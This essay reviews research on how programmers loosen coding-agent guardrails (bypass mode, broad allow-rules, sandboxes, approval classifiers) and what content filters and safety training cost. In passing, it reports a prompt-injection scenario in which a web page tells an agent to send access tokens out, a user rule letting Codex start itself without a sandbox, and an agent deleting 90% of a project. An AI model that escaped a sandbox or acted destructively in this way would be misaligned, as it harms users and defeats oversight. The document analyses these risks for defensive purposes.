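In Anthropic's August post, 5% of command-line users allowed any shell command, and "another 43%" had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permit nearly as much. It is unclear from the post whether these are percentages of all active users or only of the 49.5% who had made a rule. If they cover all active users, 48% had little protection left for shell commands, and nearly everyone who made a rule made a very broad one. If they cover only users who had made a rule, about 24% of active users had little protection left. Either way, the practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

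UpGuard (2026), a security firm, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that programmers had uploaded to public projects on GitHub. Of these files, 14.5% let the agent run any Python program, 14.4% let it run any program in Node (a system for running JavaScript), and 2.6% let it open a shell and run any command. At most 31.5% of the files therefore had at least one of these rules, well short of 48%. This makes the second reading of Anthropic's figures somewhat more plausible. But a programmer with ten projects may have ten files, and one broad rule in any of them could put that person in Anthropic's count. UpGuard also published in January, five months before the date of Anthropic's figures, and the rules had been spreading.

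In 22.2% of the files, the agent could delete files without asking, and in 19.7% it could send code to a shared server. The second most common permission, in 29.0% of files, was for `find`, which searches for files but can also run any other command on what it finds. A user who means to allow only searches therefore also allows the agent to run other commands. Only 1.1% of files contained a rule that forbade anything.

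UpGuard concludes that many programmers put convenience ahead of long-term security. That is plausible, but Claude Code's design also contributed. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which prevents further prompts only if it is broad enough to cover the next variation. Many users probably accepted the suggested wording rather than writing their own. Saved rules also stay in the file after the task ends, so users may have long forgotten some of these permissions.

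The sample is also clearly biased, because programmers normally keep this file out of shared code and UpGuard could study only those who had not. They may be less careful than average, or working on hobby projects where little is at stake. Files of this kind also can't show the use of bypass mode, because a project's settings can't start it. Studies of public code can therefore measure how far users have narrowed the prompt, but not how often they have switched it off.

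OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with the word `python`, which Codex could then run outside the sandbox. The paper gives no percentage. One user's settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so Codex could start another copy of itself with neither prompts nor sandbox. That single rule gave the agent a way to remove every restriction. OpenAI's staff presumably understand the sandbox better than most of its customers do, so ignorance is unlikely to fully explain these rules.

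### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. The company sees this high rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them.

But careful reviewers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. Codex's Auto-review approved about 99% of requests in OpenAI's internal use. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the sandbox handled 9,280 of 10,000 actions without review, and the reviewer denied seven of the remaining 720. The mix of requests differs between the two products, and Auto-review will have missed some bad ones. Still, a programmer who reads every line could have a 97% approval rate.

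Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, against 3% of permission prompts. This is good evidence that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes. It is weaker evidence about how closely they read permission prompts, because a plan contains much more to disagree with. A user may reject a plan because it is too ambitious or picks the wrong library, but rarely has a reason to reject a request to run the project's tests.

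The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% means that rejections fell by more than half, from seven in every hundred prompts to three. Allow-rules should have lowered the approval rate, since they keep routine approvals out of the count. People may have become less attentive. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that anyone would want to refuse, or the users who rejected the most may have moved to auto mode. Anthropic's two percentages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

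Approval rates need to be considered alongside other kinds of evidence. For example, in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. In the experiment in Anthropic's August post, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands.

### Replacement at OpenAI and Cursor

There is less data on people choosing another safeguard in place of prompts. In late April 2026, about a week after Auto-review was released, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token usage inside OpenAI. Tokens are the units of text a model processes. An agent that works unattended for hours uses many of them, so most of the usage may come from a minority of people.

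OpenAI's staff may not have had a free choice either. OpenAI has described managed settings for its own use of Codex that permit only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes, which rules out Full Access. Employees under those settings who are tired of prompts can switch to Auto-review but cannot turn off the sandbox. The internal figure therefore suggests that people will accept a reviewer when it is the easiest way to avoid interruptions. It doesn't show how many would choose one if Full Access were also available. Trębacz and colleagues list switching to Full Access among the risks that prompts create, but they don't report how many users do it.

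Cursor began introducing a sandbox for its agents in late 2025. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Haugland (2026) and two colleagues at the company report that a third of requests on supported systems were running in it by February. Cursor recommends the sandbox, but its menu also offers "Ask Every Time" and "Run Everything", according to company support staff and users in the forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*. The remaining two-thirds would therefore include requests from users who approved every command as well as from users who let commands run without approval, and Cursor has not said how many came from each group.

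### Safeguards that deployers add or leave out

The February study from Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) and had Claude judge the context of each. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic attributes this partly to approving each step becoming less practical as the number of steps grows.

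The remaining 20% may include deployers who never built a safeguard and others who have one elsewhere in their systems, where Anthropic can't see it, so it can't be read as the share who switched one off. When Anthropic checked the results by hand, Claude had sometimes reported a person in the loop where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 80% as an upper limit on direct human oversight. The sample also gives most weight to agents that make many calls, so it can't be converted into a share of companies.

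These data don't cover content filters or trained refusals. A coding agent's logs don't show how many Slack administrators choose None, or how many applicants Stability AI allows to run without its safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it on their own computer to refuse less, and the developer would have no record of the change. Counts of such altered models and their downloads could give a rough measure of demand, but they wouldn't show whether anyone used the models, or whether people wanted fewer needless refusals or help with something harmful.

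## Surveys and interviews: the reasons people give

Usage records show that many people loosen the guardrails on their coding agents, but not why. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated the reasons. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, about how they handle permission requests. They then turned the recurring answers into a questionnaire, which 115 practitioners completed.

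The respondents came from the researchers' contacts, social media and Reddit groups about software and AI agents, and just over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages therefore describe this group and not programmers in general. Only 107 people answered the questions about permissions, because the questionnaire ended early for the other eight, who said they had not noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of the eight may have had agents that no longer ask.

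### How people say they handle prompts

| Share of the 107 | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| 47.7% | They read requests carefully |
| 33.6% | They skim requests |
| 31.8% | They check which file the request names |
| 25.2% | They focus on the command or title |
| 20.6% | They approve by default |
| 22.4% | They refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time |
| 33.6% | They have become less careful over time |

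The first five shares add up to well over 100%, which means many people ticked more than one answer. The same person may read one request carefully and skim the next. One in five admitted to approving by default.

### Why they loosen a guardrail

The complaint most closely related to performance is that approval requests interrupt work. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another read each request before approving it and found this exhausting.

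A third interviewee said that his or her own work involved too many prompts to read them all. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of these cases. They also argue that such users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports all describe harm or a security flaw, so they can't show how common automatic approval is among people whose agents behave well.

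Users may also lose little protection by not reading a prompt if they couldn't recognise a dangerous action from it. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Zhong and colleagues counted 31 reports in which uninformative prompts contributed to the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a preview of the changes would.

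People also pay less attention as they get used to an agent. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent repeatedly asked for similar ones. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of respondents have become less careful, since people had to report this about themselves. Similarly, 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. That is reasonable for common mistakes, which would have shown up by then, but not for rare disasters.

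Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because the user may just be tired or in a hurry. Claude Code comes close to this when it offers to save an allow-rule after a series of similar approvals.

Trust in the vendor or tool made 57.0% of respondents more willing to grant a permission. One interviewee mentioned the vendor's reputation and its safeguards around dangerous operations. Such trust can be limited, though. Another interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to," and wondered which files the agent was opening.

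Deadlines matter as well, because checking takes time and any damage from skipping it may not appear until later. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with other people agreed more often, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

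The most popular reason for granting permission in Salerno and colleagues' survey was a sandbox, with 82.2% more likely to do so in a controlled or isolated environment. Nearly as many, 81.3%, were more likely to when the request had a clearly bounded scope. The sandbox is also the reason that best fits the calculation in the section on earlier research, because it limits the loss whether or not anyone reads the prompt. If the sandbox is set up correctly, someone who grants permission more readily because of it is replacing one guardrail with another.

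But sandboxes can also obstruct work. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to GPUs. The agent then offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

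The main complaint about content filters, which require no input from the user, is probably that they block work. None of these surveys covered filters, but in its advice to administrators, described earlier, Slack cites blocked questions about company policy and security as a reason to lower them.

### The limits people keep

Some interviewees gave an agent blanket approval but still kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off limits. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same of email and other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, though 69.2% were less likely to allow it than other actions. One interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and prefers to delete it by hand if the reason is good.

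Almost all respondents (98.1%) were comfortable with read-only access. But an agent can get a password by reading files, and Codex's default sandbox lets it read most of the disk. Many users may therefore have already given an agent access to passwords, which they say they would never do. Few users seem to write their limits into the settings. Hardly any of the Claude Code files that UpGuard collected contained rules forbidding anything, though some programmers may have kept such rules in their personal settings.

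*From Delegation to Action Approval* found the same order of concern. Of seven types of action, developers were least likely to approve the reading of secrets and other sensitive files without close review, though 21% often did. They were most likely to approve access to the internet and other outside services this way, and 36% often did.

Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 70.1% also reported overseeing an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. The survey of 203 developers gives some reason to doubt that people adjust in this way. It asked how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining variation may include individuals adjusting in their own ways, so the result doesn't rule out that people respond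 to risk. But for six of the seven types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, approved actions without close review more often than the others.

### Why surveys and usage records differ

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. In *Agents on a leash*, it reported that 63% "rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot" and that 60% block agents from making unapproved system changes. These results seem at odds with Anthropic's finding that a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

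Only 59% of respondents used agents at work, yet 60% said they block unapproved changes, so Stack Overflow probably asked only agent users these questions. If so, the remaining 37% of agent users let agents run on autopilot more than rarely. Assuming they did so in two-thirds of their sessions, and everyone had the same number of sessions, about a quarter of all sessions would run on autopilot, the same share as in Anthropic's records. The two figures are compatible, but they don't confirm each other. Only about half of Stack Overflow's respondents used Claude Code, and GitHub Copilot was more popular.

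The respondents were also self-selected. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026), an open call on the company's blog, asked readers whether they were still "in the loop" or now oversaw "a bot that’s doing the driving". Stack Overflow's better-known annual survey has a similar weakness because, as Our World in Data points out, frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Programmers who still visit a site where other people answer their questions may also be slower than most to hand work to an agent. Anthropic's session counts are biased the other way, towards heavy users.

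Respondents may also interpret the word "autopilot" differently. A programmer who works in bypass mode but watches the screen might say that the agent never runs on autopilot. Someone who approves every prompt unread might say the same, since a person did technically approve each action. Salerno and colleagues used milder wording, and 40.2% of their respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

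People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Similarly, 73.0% of survey respondents claimed to fully understand what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey and interview samples were different, but having to explain something aloud probably exposes gaps in understanding that a survey question misses.

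Watching people work avoids some of these problems. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers over video for about 45 minutes each. Nine carefully reviewed every change the agent made, and three others mostly checked whether the program worked. On average, the developers had the agent carry out only about two steps per instruction. Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals keep agents under close control.

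That may be true of the code, though people probably check more when a researcher is watching. It is much less clear for permission prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be chance. So a programmer can honestly report being careful with code and still click through permission prompts. Code stays in the project and can be reviewed later, but a command may leave nothing in the code to check.

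Knowing the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. People who approve freely may also run into more trouble. Either way, telling users about past accidents looks unlikely to change their habits by itself.

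### The case for bypass mode

Questionnaires ask mainly about annoyance and risk, so they may miss what people gain from working without the prompts. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes this gain at length. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave the talk to a meetup of Claude Code users in October 2025. The audience cheered his slide saying they should always use bypass mode, but not the next slide, which said they should never use it.

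Willison said Claude Code in bypass mode "feels like a completely different product". In the default mode at the time, he had to watch the agent constantly and approve an action every few steps. In bypass mode he could leave it with a hard problem and do something else. He gave three examples from the previous 48 hours. In one, the agent got a new text-recognition model running on unusual hardware in 40 minutes, with three further instructions, while he had breakfast. In another, it made a Perl program from 2001 run in a web browser. He called all three projects "side quests", done out of curiosity alongside his other work. He suspected that many people who see little value in coding agents have never tried them this way.

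If prompts remove the whole benefit of delegating, that is a stronger argument against them than the few seconds each one takes. But Willison had little to lose, because most of his code is open source and much of what he gives to agents is research code with no secrets in it. The same choice would be harder to defend for a programmer whose computer holds customer records.

Willison warns about prompt injection, such as a web page containing instructions for the agent to send access tokens to an outside server. Such theft requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. He recommends running the agent in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer, and restricting its network access so that it can't send the data out. He considers file access easy to limit and network access much harder.

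He therefore wants to replace the prompts with some other protection. He also rejects AI systems that try to detect attacks, because he considers a defence that sometimes fails useless for security. That standard makes sense against an attacker who can keep trying until something gets through, but it is too strict for an agent's own mistakes, which don't adapt to the defence.

Other developers want something similar. When *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work. But 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clearer view of its actions, or a way to contain or undo any damage. One respondent wanted to decide what the agent could access, change or delete "without having to supervise every action". Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions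 or resources, and 57.9% wanted lasting information or logs to review afterwards.

Limits will probably help more than logs because they still work when nobody is paying attention. Only 20% of the 203 developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skipped or only partly read the agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read.

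## What guardrails cost in time, money and task success

In the surveys, users complained that guardrails interrupt them, slow them down and block harmless work, but the surveys did not measure how much. Developers and researchers have measured some of these effects, which vary widely. One content classifier adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a model, while one method of safety training almost halved a model's average score on maths and science tests.

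### Waiting time

The delay a content filter adds depends on when it runs. Suppose the filter takes *f* seconds, the model's first word appears after *a* seconds, and the whole answer takes *b* seconds.

| When the filter runs | First word appears after | Added wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | f + a | f |
| Alongside the model | the larger of f and a | f − a if the filter is slower, otherwise none |
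| After the model | b + f | (b − a) + f |

The last row assumes that the product would otherwise show the answer as the model writes it. In an invented example, the filter takes 0.3 seconds, and the model takes 0.7 seconds to produce its first word and 4 seconds to finish the answer. If the filter runs before the model, the user sees the first word after 1 second. If the two run side by side, it appears after 0.7 seconds, as it would with no filter. If the filter runs after the model has finished, the first word appears after 4.3 seconds. The filter accounts for only 0.3 seconds of that, so a faster one would hardly help.

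A filter can also check the reply in batches while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that works this way. If the classifier keeps pace with the model, the user waits only for the check on the first batch. But it may cut off an answer partway through.

A delay too short to notice in a chat can be an audible pause on the phone. In *AI safety & conduct*, Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service agents, advises customers to consider disabling filters for voice agents to reduce delay, because every filter adds another pass. The advice covers only six optional filters, for things like abusive language and personal data, and a basic check always stays on. Yellow.ai doesn't give the delay in milliseconds and tells customers to measure the effect themselves.

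A coding agent has to wait for each check to finish. With a two-pass approval classifier, the average delay per checked action is t₁ + r × t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the times for each pass and r is the share of actions that need the second pass. Neither of Anthropic's main posts on auto mode gives these times. If the first pass took 0.5 seconds, the second took 5 seconds, and 8.5% of actions needed both, the average delay would be about 0.9 seconds, or a minute and a half over 100 checked actions. A programmer who spends 6 seconds on each approval prompt would need ten minutes for the same 100 actions, and the agent would have to wait whenever the programmer was away. Actions that skip the classifier, such as file reads, add no delay.

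### Computing cost

The best figures on how a content classifier affects computing and refusals come from Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving information it should withhold. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's accompanying announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*.

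Cunningham and colleagues then tried several designs that needed less computation. Their final version first applies a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. A separate classifier checks the exchange only if the probe flags it as suspicious, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. The probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion.

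| System | Computing cost relative to the first generation | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both prompt and reply | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt system used about as much compute as the original, the final version adds about 0.8% (3.5% of 23.7%), close to the "roughly 1%" reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

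Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the first generation refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.38% was also an increase in refused conversations, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those flagged queries may have deserved a refusal, although the summary describes them all as harmless.

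The rate for some users can also be much higher than the average over all traffic. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists probably run into this system far more often than the people who make up most of the traffic.

Anthropic gives auto mode's second pass nearly the same input as the first, so it can reuse most of the earlier computation and adds little cost. On plans where Anthropic no longer charges for the classifier, users have no financial reason to prefer bypass mode.

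### Wrong blocks in long runs

Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The quick first pass flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second pass reduced that to 0.4%.

Even a small rate adds up when an agent takes many actions. If each check has a chance p of wrongly blocking a harmless action, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in n actions is

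1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, and the chance passes 50% at 173 actions. If actions were blocked on the first pass alone, almost every run of 100 would include a wrong block, and the average would be eight or nine.

The errors are probably not independent. If the classifier mistakes a company's test server for a live one, it may block every command that touches that server. The average would still be 0.4 wrong blocks per 100 actions, but fewer runs would have wrong blocks, and each of those would have several. Three blocks in a row make the agent stop and ask. If errors were independent, three specific actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. In practice, an unnecessary stop is more likely to happen because the agent keeps trying variations on the same harmless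 command.

According to Anthropic, a wrong block usually leads to one retry because the agent finds another way to proceed. This is much less disruptive than a sandbox failure that makes the task impossible. However, the 0.4% rate may not hold elsewhere. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted, so a company that hasn't listed its other systems as trusted may see more wrong blocks than Anthropic's staff did.

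Gusto, a company that makes payroll and other business software, found that the classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a wrong block. Mistakes could therefore account for most of Gusto's denials, or for few of them if its sessions involve fewer checks. Someone would have to review the denied actions to find out. *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website (Vorwerck, 2026), quotes a Gusto engineer as saying that when the classifier stopped him "it made sense".

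### Refusals by current models

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two configurations with the same weights. Claude Fable is for the public and has classifiers that block certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers block harmless requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted a wider margin of safety for a model that is better at hacking. When tested without the classifiers, the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, so most of the unnecessary refusals that Fable users see probably come from the classifiers, not from the model's training.

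A refusal costs the user more when it comes after the model has started work, because the user pays for that work but gets no result. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports tests of the model on biological data analysis, in which the safeguards refused both dangerous and harmless tasks. On most of LatchBio's benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, it had already run four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens.

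LatchBio therefore recommends setting up a fallback model to take over blocked requests. Anthropic's own apps automatically passed requests blocked on Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

Anthropic said fallback happens in under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. The index probably contains more advanced science than ordinary use does, which could explain the difference.

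### What benchmark scores include

When a fallback model takes over the tasks that safeguards block, it is unclear what a benchmark score measures. Suppose the safeguards block a share r of the tasks, and the main model would have solved a share s of those. If the evaluator counts every blocked task as a failure, the score drops by r × s. If the fallback model solves a share t of the blocked tasks, the score drops by only r × (s − t). For example, if the safeguards block 8% of tasks, and the main model would have solved 70% of those while the fallback solves 60%, the score drops by 5.6 percentage points without the fallback and 0.8 with it.

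Vals AI, an independent testing company, has published scores calculated both ways. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives its figures for Fable 5, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers the newer model.

| Benchmark | Model | Score with fallback | Score if blocked tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a range of professional tasks) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
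| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Without a fallback model, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 answered that share correctly in Fable's place. On Terminal-Bench, the fallback models helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and about 16 of those succeeded. On the Vals Index, using a fallback made almost no difference. How much these classifiers reduce performance thus depends heavily on the user's field. A business analyst may never notice them, while a biologist could find a top-ranked model nearly useless without a fallback.

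Evaluators have no common rule for scoring answers written by fallback models. Artificial Analysis includes them in its scores, and did so again for Fable 5.1, for which fallback models wrote about 4% of the output (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the results separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the safeguards don't necessarily explain the whole gap. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

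None of these comparisons shows how Fable would have scored with its classifiers off. Measuring that would require running Mythos on the same tasks, which outside evaluators could not do because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Anthropic states in its system card which tests used Mythos 5.1 and which used Fable 5.1, but a reader who doesn't check may credit the public product with a score from a version that most customers can't use.

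The scores also concern content classifiers only. They don't show how a coding agent would do with permission prompts or a sandbox.

### Safety training and reasoning

A classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, but safety training alters the weights that the model also uses for everything else. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the "alignment tax" or "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. If J(θ₀) is the model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) its score afterwards, the change is

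Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

and there is a tax whenever Δ is negative.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses in *Safety Tax*. They further trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with refusals. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, put the same short piece of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, from the existing SafeChain dataset, put long reasoning first. They then tested the model on three sets of maths and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions.

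| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe, but left it worse at these problems than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the model's performance much less, but also improved its safety much less. On a second model, from DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science score by only about one point, perhaps because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples in a similar style. On a third model, LIMO32B, the science score fell by eight points and the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

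These results contradict the SafeChain paper, which reported that training on SafeChain could even improve reasoning on some tests. The size of the loss in reasoning evidently depends on the model and the training method. One of the three tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain amounts to three problems. The much larger fall after DirectRefusal appears on all three tests and is probably not due to chance.

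Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *SAVeR²* trains the model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can verify. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance. That finding seems to conflict with the poor result for DirectRefusal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

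Commercial models probably lose much less than half their reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues added safety training as a separate last step, with a small set of examples and nothing to keep the reasoning intact. They acknowledge that this simplifies how companies work. DeepSeek, for example, described a final stage for its R1 model that was meant to make it more harmless and refine its reasoning at the same time. Developers could get at least a rough estimate of the loss in their own products by running the same reasoning tests on the finished model and on a version with no safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" version Anthropic mentions in its system card.

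Because no setting undoes this training, any loss gives users a reason to prefer a different model, but no reason to enter bypass mode.

### Checks written in ordinary code

A different kind of guardrail doesn't seem to reduce task success. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies "symbolic guardrails", fixed rules in ordinary program code. For instance, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code checks that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. If it doesn't, the cancellation fails and the agent receives an error message that explains why.

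Hong and colleagues added such checks to three benchmarks and compared success on the first try. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the guardrails had no effect.

| Benchmark | Model | Without checks | With checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service (50 tasks) | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline service (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
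| In-car assistant (100 tasks) | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records (300 tasks) | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

Success rose in every row, but chance could easily explain both airline results, where GPT-5's improvement was a single task. On the medical benchmark, Hong and colleagues had replaced the two general tools with eight specific ones before adding the checks. With the original tools, the agent had succeeded on 64% of tasks, and the increase from there to 67% was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that these checks don't greatly reduce task success, but weaker evidence that they generally help.

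Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages explain the gains. Without a check, the agent breaks a rule and finishes with a wrong result, whereas an agent that is stopped learns from the error message which rule it was about to break and can try something else. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's claim that a blocked coding agent usually finds another way. However, Claude Code now tends to give the agent a stock phrase instead of a reason, which should make recovery harder.

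This is compatible with the results on safety training. Huang and colleagues trained the model for safety and then tested it on maths and science problems in which safety played no part, so the training was very unlikely to raise its scores and could lower them in many ways. Hong and colleagues left the model unchanged and intervened only when it was about to break a rule. Their airline benchmark also includes customers who ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. Following the rules is part of the task in those cases, so a check that stops the refund helps the agent succeed.

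The approach works best when someone can write the rules in advance. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of the requirements they examined, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. But all of their agents had a narrow job and a limited set of tools. They think listing the rules is far harder for a general agent such as Claude Code, where the same command to delete a folder may be routine in one project and disastrous in another. An approval classifier is meant to judge such cases, but it also produces false positives.

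### Interruptions and output

Sandboxes and approval classifiers both reduce interruptions without removing protection altogether. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. With that reduction, the programmer in the earlier example would answer 8 prompts a day instead of 50, and spend a little over 3 hours a year on them instead of 20. Anthropic published no details of how it measured the reduction, and its engineers may be better than most at setting up a sandbox.

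Maintaining a sandbox uses up some of what it saves. In its March 2026 post, Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but laborious, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. A programmer who works on one self-contained project may have to configure the sandbox only once, but someone who moves between many systems will have to do it repeatedly and may reasonably prefer a classifier.

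Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That means about 89% fewer interruptions per hour of work, a slightly larger reduction than the sandbox achieved. However, Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes, and those who chose auto mode may already have been giving Claude longer tasks.

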